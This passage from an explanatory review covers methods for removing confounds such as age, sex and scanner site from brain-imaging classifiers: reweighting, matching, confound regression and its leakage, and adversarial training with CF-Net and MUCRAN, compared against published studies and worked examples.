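where *y*ᵢ is the diagnosis and *c*ᵢ the covariate. The top is the share of people in the sample with that diagnosis, and the bottom is the share among people with the same covariate value.

In the invented study, half of all participants are patients, but 80% of participants over 65 are patients. An old patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and a young patient gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The 800 old patients then count as 500 people, and so do the 200 young patients. The weighted controls are also split equally between old and young, so the age rule's weighted accuracy is 50%.

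The weights had less effect on real scans. Rao and colleagues tested them on two problems, training on samples in which the confound was linked to the target and testing on people in whom the two were not linked. The model was a penalised linear regression, not a deep network.

| Target | Confound | Mean squared error, confound ignored | Mean squared error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia test score, ADNI | Sex | 8.02 | 8.02 |
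| Age, IXI | Scanning site | 30.08 | 29.91 |

In nine of the 16 training samples, the weighted and unweighted models made identical predictions. The weights reduced the imbalance, as measured by standardised differences, but hardly changed what the model learned. In contrast, models trained on samples without the link predicted both targets more accurately. Reweighting slightly narrowed the difference between the errors for men and women across the range of dementia scores, from 4.79 to 4.56.

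Rao and colleagues suspect that the number of features limited the effect of reweighting. Each ADNI scan had 157,026 features, and each training sample had 100 people. A model with so many more features than examples can fit almost every example closely whatever its weight, which leaves little error for the weights to redistribute. If this explanation is right, reweighting could also have little effect on large neural networks, which can fit their training scans almost perfectly. Discarding people avoids this problem because the network never trains on their scans.

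Reweighting also cannot add a combination that is missing from the sample. OASIS-1 contains no patients under 60, so no weights can balance its 218 younger controls. The only way to break the link between age and diagnosis is to drop those controls. When a combination is present but rare, reweighting gives the few people in it large weights, so the result depends on how typical they are. If the invented study's 200 young patients had an unusual early form of the disease, reweighting would make that form two and a half times as influential.

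Oversampling is equivalent to reweighting by whole numbers. If each young patient and each old control appears four times in the data, every cell has 800 entries, and the weights have the same four-to-one ratio as before. Researchers must set the test people aside before copying. If they make the four copies first and then split the data at random into five parts, a copied person in the test set will have another copy in the training set more than 99% of the time, and a network that merely remembers the person will look accurate.

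### Dropping or copying young drinkers

Rane and colleagues compared balancing by discarding examples with balancing by copying them in a study of alcohol misuse. Their data came from IMAGEN, a European project that followed adolescents at eight centres and scanned 1,182 of them at age 22. Risky drinking was more common among young men than young women at most centres, and more common in Dublin, London and Nottingham than at the mainland centres. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier, none of them a deep network, on 719 measurements of brain structure.

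Before balancing, sex alone or centre alone could predict drinking. Either discarding people from the larger groups or copying people from the smaller groups brought both predictions down to chance. The prediction from the scan remained significant after copying but became non-significant after discarding.

The loss may have occurred because the scans had predicted drinking partly through sex and centre, or because the classifiers had too few people left to learn from. Rane and colleagues favour the second explanation, since discarding had removed about 100 to 250 people from the training data. They chose copying for their main analysis, and their final classifiers predicted binge drinking with a balanced accuracy of 78% from scans at age 22, 75.5% at 19 and 73.5% at 14.

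The success of copying supports their explanation, but not conclusively. Rane and colleagues balanced only the training data, so sex and drinking were still linked among the test people. A classifier that receives only sex cannot learn this link from balanced data. But a flexible classifier with 719 measurements might fit the original and the copied people equally well, in which case the copies would have little effect, like the weights in Rao and colleagues' models. The classifier could then still rely somewhat on sex. Scoring the final classifiers on test people with the same share of men in both groups would show whether they did.

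The classifiers also generalised poorly to new centres. When Rane and colleagues held out one centre at a time, accuracy was close to chance, and lowest in Dublin and Nottingham. Neither a centre's sex ratio nor its share of drinkers explained these differences in accuracy. Balancing stops a classifier from using a centre's drinking rate, but the classifier may still learn signs of drinking that hold only at the centres in the training data.

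### Selection that makes the test easier

Matching after the scans are complete can also distort the score. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte used scans of 122 women and 95 men to try to predict sex from patterns of grey matter without help from brain size. One method they tried was to drop people until sex and brain size no longer correlated. They expected accuracy to fall because the classifier had lost a strong cue, but it did not.

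Snoek and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew how much of the signal belonged to the confound. Accuracy after dropping people was higher than it should have been. They traced the error to which people were dropped. The procedure tends to remove those who are hard to classify, leaving a sample in which the brain features correlate more strongly with the label than they did in the full one, so accuracy rises even though the classifier has not improved.

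The problem arises because the decision to keep or drop a person depends on that person's label, even for people who later serve as test cases. Snoek and colleagues call this an indirect form of circularity. Drawing many matched samples and averaging the results, as Leming and Suckling did, reduces the effect of chance in any single draw, but it would not remove an error that goes in the same direction in every draw. Their AUROC of 0.80 may therefore be somewhat too high, although they matched people by a different procedure, and nobody has measured the bias from that procedure.

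Matching can make a test harder or easier, depending on what it removes. Age-matching the hospital sample removed the young controls, who were the easiest to classify, whereas the procedure in the simulations removed difficult cases.

To limit the damage, researchers can balance only the training data and leave the test set unchanged, as Rane and colleagues did. If they need a matched test set to detect a shortcut, they can choose it before training and compare the original and retrained networks on the same people, so that any selection effect applies to both. Snoek and colleagues prefer to regress the confound out of the features.

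The cleanest solution is to match the groups during recruitment. Researchers can match on age and sex, which they know before scanning, but not on brain size or head motion. With a rare disorder, they may not be able to turn any patients away.

### What matching leaves in place

Matching on each covariate separately can leave a perfect shortcut intact. Consider a study in two hospitals, with 100 people in each cell.

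| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 men | 100 women |
| Controls | 100 women | 100 men |

Suppose half of the patients are men from one hospital and half are women from another, while half of the controls are women from the first hospital and half are men from the second. Sex alone or hospital alone would classify people correctly 50% of the time, but the two together would classify everyone correctly. A network that can read sex and scanner from the scan could do the same. Leming and Suckling's algorithm would catch this because it requires a counterpart in the same bin on every covariate at once. Checking the covariates one by one, as many papers do in their table of participants, would not.

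Even exact matching on all covariates together does not stop a network from using age in combination with other features. Suppose the hippocampus is large in younger controls, medium in younger patients and older controls, and small in older patients, and all four groups are the same size. Age alone then does not predict diagnosis. Hippocampal size alone classifies 75% of people correctly, because a medium hippocampus is equally common in patients and controls. A network that uses both can classify everyone correctly by applying a lower size cutoff to older people.

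Leming and Suckling concede this point and illustrate it with a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Black fur does not distinguish the two, but the classifier may still use it to narrow the choice to panthers and black Labradors, which are easy to tell apart. Similarly, they write, a network trained on balanced data may sort people internally by age, head size or motion and treat the groups differently.

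Leming and colleagues had seen signs of such sorting in the autism project. For each unit in one layer of the trained networks, they found the ten scans that activated it most. Even after balancing, some groups of units responded mainly to scans of one kind, such as those from a single collection, while others responded to a mixture. This agrees with the work of Achara and colleagues, whose more balanced network still encoded sex well enough for a linear probe to reach an AUROC of 0.76.

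A good doctor would often use age in this way, and doing so does not make a classifier depend on the age gap in its training data. The rule in the hippocampus example works in any clinic, whatever the ages of its patients. Using age this way becomes a problem when the combination arises only from how patients were recruited, as in the two hospitals.

Matching also changes the make-up of the training data, which can affect a network for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* found that having more women in the training set tended to improve the networks' performance on both sexes. It suggests that men and women with the same diagnosis may differ in how far the disease has progressed, which would make women's scans more useful for training.

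A network's score after matching on sex can therefore change because the shortcut has gone, because the ratio of men to women is different, or because the sample is smaller. Researchers could help separate these causes by training a third network on a subset with the same size and sex ratio as the matched sample, but with the original link between sex and diagnosis. If it did as well as the matched network on a matched test set, the change in score would have little to do with the shortcut.

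Matching also leaves unrecorded confounds in place, and Rao and colleagues consider such confounds almost certain in imaging studies because the samples are small. In their own ADNI data, for example, age was correlated with the dementia score in the 400 people they used to study the effect of sex.

Some confounds are not properties of the patient. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports a shortcut caused by skull removal that persisted after the researchers matched on age and sex, used only scans from one phase of ADNI with the same magnetic field strength and slice thickness, and kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data.

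## How much data does balancing cost?

Matching on age keeps 800 of the 2,000 people in the invented study, because the data allow only 200 patient-control pairs among people over 65 and 200 among the rest.

### Adding a second covariate

Suppose 90% of the patients and 30% of the controls are men in every age group. Matching on age and sex pairs each patient with a control of the same sex and age group.

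| Group | Patients | Controls | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men over 65 | 720 | 60 | 60 |
| Women over 65 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| Men of 65 or under | 180 | 240 | 180 |
| Women of 65 or under | 20 | 560 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 340 |

The 340 pairs contain 680 people, about a third of the study.

The number of pairs in a group is the smaller of its two counts, and splitting the group can never raise that number. If a split divides the patients into *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the controls into *b*₁ and *b*₂, then

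min(*a*₁, *b*₁) + min(*a*₂, *b*₂) ≤ min(*a*₁ + *a*₂, *b*₁ + *b*₂),

because the pairs on the left can't use more patients or more controls than the whole group has. The number stays the same only if the same class is the scarcer one in both halves (or the two are equal). Young patients are scarcer than young controls among both men and women, so the young group still yields 200 pairs after the split. In the older group, controls are scarcer among men and patients among women, and the pairs fall from 200 to 140.

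The inequality also applies when an age bin is split in two, though moving the bin edges, as when three equal bins become four, can occasionally raise the count by chance. Leming and Suckling therefore narrowed their bins only as far as necessary. Their five covariates make 243 cells with three bins each, but 100,000 with ten bins each, far more than their 16,970 scans.

Balancing within small cells discards people even if the covariates are unrelated to the diagnosis. If people fall into cells at random, with an average of four patients and four controls per cell, the two counts will usually differ by chance, and about 28% of people will have no match. With an average of one patient and one control per cell, about 52% will have no match.

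Recruiting more controls reduces the number of patients that balancing discards. If the invented study had 4,000 controls with the same mix of ages, 800 of them would be over 65, and matching on age would keep every patient.

But a large pool does not always help. In *Challenges in multi-task learning for fMRI-based diagnosis*, Harvey, Moreau and colleagues (2024) studied carriers of seven rare genetic variants, in groups of 19 to 103 people. They used the matching algorithm from Leming's autism project to find controls of similar age, sex, head motion and overall brain signal, scanned at the same site. For one carrier the algorithm failed repeatedly, and the researchers picked the closest control by hand. In another group, the 32 carriers of a deletion on chromosome 16 had an average age of 22, while their matched controls had an average age of 32. With only 32 people in each class, the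 algorithm's statistical test can miss a gap of that size.

### Who is left after matching

The people who remain after matching are not typical of their class. Men over 65 make up 72% of the patients before matching on age and sex but 18% afterwards, because only 60 of the 720 could be matched. The share of patients aged 65 or under rises from 20% to 59%. Similarly, matching men and women on head size for a sex classifier keeps women with large heads and men with small ones.

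Training on a matched sample of mostly young patients does little harm if the disorder looks the same at every age. But if the young patients have an unusual early form, the network mostly learns to recognize a form that few patients in the clinic have. Its test score would not reveal the problem, because it is measured on the same kind of people.

### The effective size of a reweighted sample

Reweighting keeps all 2,000 people, but some of them then count for little. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

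*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of person *i*. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give an average of about the same precision. If all the weights are equal, it is simply the number of people.

In the invented study, balancing age gives each of the 800 old patients a weight of 0.625 and each of the 200 young ones a weight of 2.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so the effective number of patients is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. The effective number of controls is also 640, for a total of 1,280 people, compared with 800 after matching. Copying young patients and old controls is equivalent to applying these weights, so it gives the same effective number.

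With two covariates, reweighting can do worse than matching. The weighting formula in the previous section gives both classes the age and sex mix of the whole study, in which 29% of people are women aged 65 or under. Only 20 patients are in that group, so each gets a weight of 14.5, and the effective number of patients drops to 208.

| Balanced on | People kept by matching | Effective people, weighted to the mix of the whole study | Effective people, weighted to the mix of the matched sample |
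|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 800 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Age and sex | 680 | 546 | 884 |

The last column avoids the problem by using a target mix that both classes can supply. But it describes a different population, with the same unusual patients as the matched sample.

These figures are based on the assumption that the weights change what the network learns, but they hardly did in Rao and colleagues' models. If the network still uses age, an effective sample size of 1,280 is less useful than it seems.

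### Training on fewer scans

How much accuracy a classifier loses with a smaller training set depends on how fast it is still improving as data are added. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, measured this with a task in which models sorted people into ten groups by age and sex, where guessing would be about 10% accurate. Logistic regression on 164 measurements of brain structure was 26.0% accurate after training on 100 people, 31.8% after 1,000 and 36.8% after 8,000. Accuracy had not levelled off at 8,000, and on this curve, cutting the training set from 2,000 people to 680 would lower accuracy by between two and three percentage points.

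Deep networks followed nearly the same curve as the linear models. Schulz and colleagues also trained a 3D convolutional network on 8,000 whole scans. It identified sex with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a linear model, and the two predicted age equally well.

Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* that comparisons unfavourable to deep networks often use measurements chosen in advance, which prevents a network from learning its own features, its main advantage. They found that networks trained on structural images in the usual way can scale particularly well. If they are right, a deep network loses more from matching than a linear model does, because it has more to gain from the people that matching excludes.

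Curves for disorders are less regular. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*) took a network already trained on 6.6 million unlabelled brain images. They fitted only a small final part to each diagnosis, using 10% to 100% of the labelled scans.

- For autism, the AUROC was 0.745 with all 956 training participants and 0.679 with 40% of them. Age matching in the invented study also keeps 40%.
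- For Alzheimer's disease against normal cognition, it was 0.850 with all the training data and 0.798 with a tenth.
- For Parkinson's disease, it was 0.610 with all the data and 0.549 with a tenth, which is close to chance.

A network trained from scratch would probably lose more, because it would have to learn what a brain looks like from the same few scans.

In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) trained linear support vector machines on structural scans and tested each one on 300 people. Here, by contrast, average accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training participants. With 100, the accuracy of individual classifiers ranged from 51% to 70%, and a classifier trained and tested on the full sample of 1,868 people reached only 61%. So when the model is simple and the signal is weak, training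 on a smaller, matched sample barely lowers average accuracy. Flint and colleagues expect more complex models to keep improving with more data, but in a competition on the same data collection, deep networks trained on about 1,000 people did no better than simple models.

### Testing on fewer people

A smaller test set makes any classifier's measured accuracy less precise. If the true accuracy is *p* and the test set has *n* people, the measured accuracy varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Suppose a classifier in the invented study is right 70% of the time and the test set contains a fifth of the people.

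| Sample | People | Test set | 95% range around 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full study | 2,000 | 400 | ± 4.5 points |
| Matched on age | 800 | 160 | ± 7.1 points |
| Matched on age and sex | 680 | 136 | ± 7.7 points |

Flint and colleagues showed that small test sets can be misleading by training one classifier for depression and scoring it on thousands of random test sets. With 20 people per test set, accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% and was at least 70% in 30% of the draws. With 100 people, it ranged from 51% to 79% and was at least 70% in 13% of the draws. All the test sets came from the same 300 people, so the larger ones overlapped, and independent samples of 100 would vary somewhat more. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans showed the same pattern, so the spread comes from the sample size, not from anything about depression.

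These errors go in both directions, but a study that happens to score 90% is more likely to be published than one that scores 50%. Small studies of depression have reported accuracies of 80% or more, while the 49 teams in the competition, working with scans of 2,240 people, got between 60% and 65%. Autism studies show the same pattern. According to *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, one study reached 79% with 80 participants, and a similar one reached 60% with 964 participants from 16 sites. The larger study was also more varied, so luck may not fully explain the difference.

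Matching turns a large study into a small one, which makes it prone to the same errors as other small studies. If a classifier scores five points lower on 136 matched people than on 400 unmatched ones, it may have lost a shortcut, or the difference may be due to chance.

In an example from outside imaging, age matching made a classifier's performance much harder to estimate. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, studied public walking recordings from 63 people who were healthy or had Parkinson's, Huntington's or motor neurone disease. The median age was 35 in the healthy group and between 47 and 68 in the patient groups. A random forest using 37 gait measurements had an AUROC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.90). Strict age matching left 28 people, seven per group, and the AUROC was 0.79 (0.65 to 0.92), which is compatible with both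 a poor classifier and an excellent one.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of sample size without matching. Random subsets of 25 people gave an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.83 for all 63, so a drop of 0.10 can come from the smaller sample alone rather than from removing a shortcut. When they matched on age and also left out the measurements that depend on walking speed, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.59. They treat this as evidence that the result depended on age, but not as a measure of how much.

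### Ensembles and matched test sets

Drawing many matched samples and training a network on each, as Leming and Suckling did, can recover some of the loss. In the invented study, a random age-matched sample includes any given old patient with a probability of one in four, so after ten samples 94% of the old patients have been used to train at least one network. But every sample contains the same 200 young patients and 200 old controls, and training more networks doesn't add to them. Over many samples, an old patient counts for about a quarter as much as a young one, the same ratio as in reweighting. The ensemble should therefore behave like a sample of at most 1,280 people rather than the full 2,000.

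The benefit of adding networks also levels off. From the rise in AUROC over their 300 networks, Leming and Suckling estimated that an unlimited number would reach 0.848, barely more than the 0.846 they already had. Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *How and why does deep ensemble coupled with transfer learning increase performance*, found that ten networks were enough. Averaging ten raised the AUROC for bipolar disorder by 3.4 percentage points over a single network, and averaging forty raised it by 3.9. For schizophrenia the gains were 1.7 and 1.8 points. Their networks shared training data and differed in their random starting weights, so an ensemble over different matched samples may need more than ten networks to use everyone's data.

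Another option is to match only the test set. Taking 50 people from each of the four age-and-diagnosis cells gives a balanced test set of 200 and leaves 1,800 for training. The model can still learn the age shortcut from the training set, where the shortcut is slightly more accurate than before. Only 150 young patients and 150 old controls remain, so the age rule is right for 83% of people instead of 80%.

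Reweighting the remaining people would bring the age rule back to 50% and leave an effective training set of 1,000. Matching the whole study first and then setting aside 200 people would leave 600 for training.

Training and testing both require young patients and old controls, and there are only 200 of each. Flint and colleagues' results suggest putting most of them in the test set if the classifier is simple, but deep networks may need them for training. Flint and colleagues also recommend publishing the trained model so that other groups can test it on their own patients, which enlarges the test set without anyone sharing scans.

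### Borrowing from healthy people and other disorders

Pretraining means training a network on a large collection for another purpose before fitting it to the patients. Healthy volunteers are suitable because they have no diagnosis that age or sex could predict, so their scans don't need balancing. Dufumier, Gori and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential of representation and transfer learning for anatomical neuroimaging*, pretrained networks on scans of about 10,000 people from the general population, then fitted them to detect schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism, using at most about 1,000 people for each. Without pretraining, the networks did about as well as standard methods. With pretraining and ensembles, they did much better on two of the three disorders, including on people from outside the training data.

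In Petiton and colleagues' study, from the same group, pretraining added 2.5 points of AUROC for bipolar disorder when they averaged forty networks, but nothing for schizophrenia. One explanation they consider is that schizophrenia is associated with faster brain ageing. Their pretraining used the volunteers' ages to teach the network which brains resemble each other, so it may overlap with the task of classifying schizophrenia. A network pretrained this way is presumably very good at estimating age from the start, so the patients and controls it then trains on need balancing at least as much as they would without pretraining.

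Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, compared networks pretrained on 69,878 scans with a linear model that used 178 measurements of brain anatomy. They found no significant difference overall across the diagnostic tasks, which included Alzheimer's disease (1,453 training participants) and Parkinson's disease (1,572). For epilepsy they had only 82 training participants, too few to train a convolutional network from scratch. The pretrained networks did better than the linear model at estimating age, a task with 62,890 training participants.

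Wu and colleagues' network did better than four other pretrained networks, but they did not compare it with a linear model on anatomical measurements, so their results don't contradict Yu's. For a matched sample of a few hundred people, a linear model may be as good a choice as a deep network. *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026) found that lightweight networks generalised more reliably than complex ones on functional scans from 20 people with early signs of Parkinson's disease and 20 controls. This is weak evidence for simpler models, because the sample was small and the study did not use cross-validation.

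Harvey and colleagues trained one network on seven genetic variants and four psychiatric conditions, with shared early layers and a separate output for each, so that small groups could benefit from the scans of the others. Accuracy improved for only 3 of these 11 and fell for the rest. The same design worked for predicting sex at the three UK Biobank sites in their data, where pooling the sites tripled the number of people. But for predicting age it did worse than a single-site network trained on the same total number of people, and the gap closed only above about 10,000 people. Harvey and colleagues conclude that a successful shared model for psychiatric diagnosis would probably need thousands of patients.

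## Can age and sex be removed from the features or the network instead?

Matching removes an age gap by excluding people. Other methods keep everyone and try to remove the traces of age and sex from the data. For classifiers that start from fixed measurements, such as the volumes of brain regions, researchers subtract the estimated effect of age from each measurement. Deep networks produce their own features, so researchers instead change the training to make age hard to recover from those features. However, subtraction can put age information back into the data in a less obvious form, and making age harder to recover from a network's features may not improve its diagnosis of matched patients.

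### Subtracting the effect of age

Confound regression handles one feature at a time. For feature *j* of person *i*, a linear regression estimates the value to expect from the person's covariates,

x̂ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ · ageᵢ + *c*ⱼ · sexᵢ,

and the classifier receives only the residual, *x*ᵢⱼ − x̂ᵢⱼ. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, call this the default way to counter confounding in observational studies.

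The subtraction removes too much when the regression attributes an effect of the disease to age. In the invented study, 70% of patients and 30% of controls have a small hippocampus, whatever their age, so age itself has no effect. But most people over 65 are patients, so 62% of the over-65s have a small hippocampus, compared with 38% of younger people. If a small hippocampus counts as 1 and a normal one as 0, the regression subtracts 0.62 from everyone over 65 and 0.38 from everyone else.

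| Residual | Small hippocampus | Normal hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 65 or under | 0.62 | −0.38 |

An old person with a small hippocampus now ranks below a young one, and the AUROC of the hippocampus in this study falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

Fitting the regression to the controls alone avoids the loss, because it removes the effect of healthy ageing and leaves whatever the disease adds. In both age groups, 30% of controls have a small hippocampus, so the regression subtracts 0.30 from everyone's value and the ranking stays the same. *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a widespread practice.

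### Why the regression belongs inside the training data

Many researchers run the regression once, on the whole dataset, and cross-validate afterwards. Snoek and colleagues found that this makes classifiers look worse than they are, in some cases significantly worse than guessing.

A classifier can score below chance after the confound is regressed out of the features. In the extreme case, where the confound matches the label exactly, the regression makes the average of every feature identical in the two classes across the whole dataset. If patients have a slightly higher average than controls on some feature in the four-fifths of the data used for training, they must have a lower average in the remaining fifth, so the classifier learns a difference that is reversed in the test data.

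The remedy is to estimate *a*, *b* and *c* on the training part of each fold and apply them unchanged to the test part. Snoek and colleagues found that this removed the bias, both in simulations and when they predicted sex from structural scans while controlling for brain size.

More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) compared the two procedures on functional scans in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*. They used linear models to predict the sex of 377 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, and regressed out brain size and age. They tested two sets of features: functional connectivity, and how similarly neighbouring points within a brain region behave over time. Without correction, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.84, respectively. Regression lowered the scores under both procedures, as expected when brain size is a strong cue.

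When the regression was fitted to the whole dataset, balanced accuracy in cross-validation dropped close to chance. The models did better on 54 further people from the same project, and fitting the regression within each fold gave an estimate closer to that performance. With 54 people, an accuracy of about 70% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but the result agrees with Snoek's simulations.

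A model in use also has to correct data from scanners and age groups that were not in its training set. More and colleagues tested this on 484 people from a collection in Rockland, New York. The training participants were 22 to 37 years old and the Rockland participants 6 to 85, so a slope estimated from young adults had to correct data from children and the elderly. Performance fell for one set of features and rose for the other. Refitting the regression on both collections together gave the best score for the first set, but the residuals still correlated with brain size, so the confound may have contributed to that score.

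### How a correction can add the confound

Even a regression fitted only to the training data can give a classifier more information about the confound than it had before, an effect Hamdan and colleagues call confound leakage. This can happen because a test person's residual depends on their age as well as their scan, and a flexible classifier can sometimes recover the age from the residual.

The four residuals in the table above are all different, so each corresponds to one combination of age group and hippocampus size. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of cutoffs, can separate all four. Trained on the invented study, it would label 0.38 and −0.62 as patients and the other two values as controls. This age rule is right 80% of the time in the study and 50% of the time in a clinic without an age gap. Before the correction, the same feature allowed 70% accuracy in both places.

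Fitting the regression to controls does not prevent the residuals from carrying information about age. If 31% of the older controls and 29% of the younger ones had a small hippocampus, coded as 1, the residuals for a small hippocampus would be 0.69 and 0.71, and a tree could separate the age groups with a cutoff between those values. Real volumes vary continuously, which would blur such a small difference, but yes-or-no features, ratings and rounded values do not.

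Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by regressing out the label itself, the strongest confound possible. On a heart-disease dataset with two yes-or-no features, a decision tree with 117 nodes had an AUROC of 0.74 before the correction, and one with five nodes reached 0.99 after it. Continuous features can also leak if their distribution is skewed. For example, a few patients might have extremely high values and a few controls extremely low ones, while everyone else is alike. Subtracting each group's average then shifts the ordinary patients down and the ordinary controls up, which separates people who had been indistinguishable. In a simulation of this kind, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

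Removing the label in this way raised the score in eight of ten public datasets for decision trees, in seven for random forests and in seven for small neural networks. Removing weaker confounds, whose correlations with the label were 0.2 to 0.8, raised it in five of the ten. Linear models appear to be safe, because they cannot exploit such small differences.

The one clinical example uses speech recordings, not brain scans. A random forest separated adults with ADHD from controls with an AUROC of 0.71, using 6,016 features from 126 people. After Hamdan and colleagues regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUROC rose to 0.86. The increase came mainly from the depression score, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61. Regressing out that score alone gave 0.91. Shuffling every feature first destroys any real signal, but regressing out the score still gave 0.84, so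 the classifier was largely using depression information that the regression had put into the features.

If a classifier's score on brain measurements rises after confound regression, researchers can check for leakage by shuffling the features and repeating the regression, or by training a classifier on the predicted values x̂ alone. A good score in either case points to leakage. The score can also rise without leakage, for example because the regression removed noise, and Hamdan and colleagues know of no test that rules leakage out.

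### Training a network against an age predictor

Confound regression needs features that exist before training begins, but a convolutional network learns its features during training. Zhao and colleagues therefore built confound removal into the training of their network, CF-Net. Besides the usual feature extractor and diagnosis predictor, CF-Net has a confound predictor that tries to estimate age from the extractor's 4,096 features. Each round of training has three steps.

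1. Update the extractor and the diagnosis predictor to reduce the diagnostic error, using scans of patients and controls.
2. Freeze the extractor and update the confound predictor to estimate age better, using controls only.
3. Freeze the confound predictor and update the extractor to make those age estimates worse, again using controls only.

In symbols, the extractor and diagnosis predictor minimise, and the confound predictor maximises,

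*L* + λ · corr²(age, estimated age),

where *L* is the diagnostic error over everyone, the squared correlation covers controls only, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1.

The confound predictor is trained only on controls for the same reason as in confound regression. If it were trained on everyone in the invented study, it would learn to use hippocampus size to estimate age, because a small hippocampus is more common among people over 65. The extractor would then have to discard a real sign of the disease. Among controls, hippocampus size does not predict age, so the extractor can keep it. HIV also speeds up brain ageing, so normal ageing can be measured only in controls.

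Zhao and colleagues compared CF-Net with an ordinary network on their 122 patients with HIV and 223 younger controls. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test people | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (345) | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Age-matched (244) | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Age-matched, younger half | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Age-matched, older half | 75.3% | 82.4% |

The ordinary network lost three points on the matched people, while CF-Net lost none. CF-Net's lead was statistically significant for all the matched people and for the younger ones, but not in the other two rows. With CF-Net, the share of younger patients recognised rose from 36% to 63%, still below the 76% for older patients.

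A new confound predictor, trained from scratch on the finished features, gives more direct evidence. The correlation between its age estimates for controls and their true ages was 0.95 on the ordinary network's features but 0.12 on CF-Net's, which is not significantly different from zero. Using a new predictor is a fairer check than reusing the one from training, because the extractor has adapted to that predictor's weaknesses.

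A second experiment shows how much the results depend on which participants are used to train the confound predictor. The task was to distinguish 334 boys from 340 girls, aged 12 to 21, using their structural scans. The girls were further into puberty, so pubertal stage was the confound. Accuracy again means balanced accuracy.

| Confound predictor trained on | Everyone | Matched on pubertal stage |
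|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Boys | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Girls | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Boys and girls | 83.0% | 83.3% |

Only the version trained on boys beat the ordinary network on the matched group, and by about one point. It gained clearly only among adolescents in early puberty, where it was 87.8% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary network. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of pubertal stages, whereas few girls were at the early ones. Correcting with a poorly chosen group gave worse results than not correcting at all. When the task is to classify a disease, healthy controls are the obvious group to use, but they also have to cover the patients' ages.

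Zhao and colleagues warn that if everyone in one group is older than everyone in the other, no method can guarantee to remove the bias using the data alone. They still recommend analysing matched groups when there are enough people.

### Eleven confounds at once

CF-Net removed one confound per experiment. When Leming and colleagues tried to extend its design to several, training often collapsed. Their network, MUCRAN (Multi-Confound Regression Adversarial Network), has two parts instead of three. An encoder reduces the scan to 1,024 features, and a single "regressor" predicts the diagnosis and all the confounds together. The 11 confounds include age, sex, employment, religion and four scanner settings. They did not expect a scan to reveal religion and included it for comparison.

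Training alternates between the regressor and the encoder. The regressor learns from the true diagnosis and confounds. It is then frozen while the encoder learns from the true diagnosis and false confounds, with every scan labelled as having the same age, the same sex, and so on. To fit these labels, the encoder must produce features from which the regressor predicts the same confounds for everyone but still predicts the correct diagnosis. Half of each training batch has equal numbers of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and the other half balances one confound at a time in rotation.

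The comparison with the baseline network, which predicts only the diagnosis, depends on which scans are counted. "Copies agreed" refers to the same ensembles of ten and 0.90 threshold as before.

| Test scans | Baseline | MUCRAN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% of 18,914 | 73.6% of 18,914 |
| All, copies agreed | 85.8% of 8,979 | 90.2% of 5,564 |
| Age-matched | 57.9% of 3,948 | 57.9% of 3,948 |
| Age-matched, copies agreed | 68.4% of 1,238 | 79.2% of 706 |

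For the last row, the 2022 preprint gives 75.3% of 857 scans, compared with 67.4% of 1,317. For the row above it, the preprint gives 58.1%, compared with 57.9%.

Leming and colleagues stress MUCRAN's 11-point lead in the last row, but the two networks were scored there on different scans. MUCRAN's copies agreed on 18% of the matched scans and the baseline's on 31%. A network that gives fewer diagnoses can usually be more accurate on those it gives. On the matched scans where the copies did not agree, both networks were right about 53% of the time. A fair comparison would raise the baseline's threshold until it also kept only 706 scans. Without that, the best reading is that agreement among MUCRAN's copies may be a better sign that a diagnosis is correct, although MUCRAN made no more correct diagnoses overall.

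MUCRAN also lost about 16 points of accuracy on the matched scans, as much as the baseline. If it had stopped using age, its drop must come mostly from the harder task or the different share of patients, and the baseline's similar drop probably does too. Leming and colleagues report that MUCRAN could no longer predict the confounds, with AUROCs within 0.1 of chance, but these figures appear to come from the regressor that the encoder had trained against, not from a new one like Zhao's. MUCRAN also removes the confounds from patients and controls alike, so it may have discarded signs of Alzheimer's disease that correlate with age.

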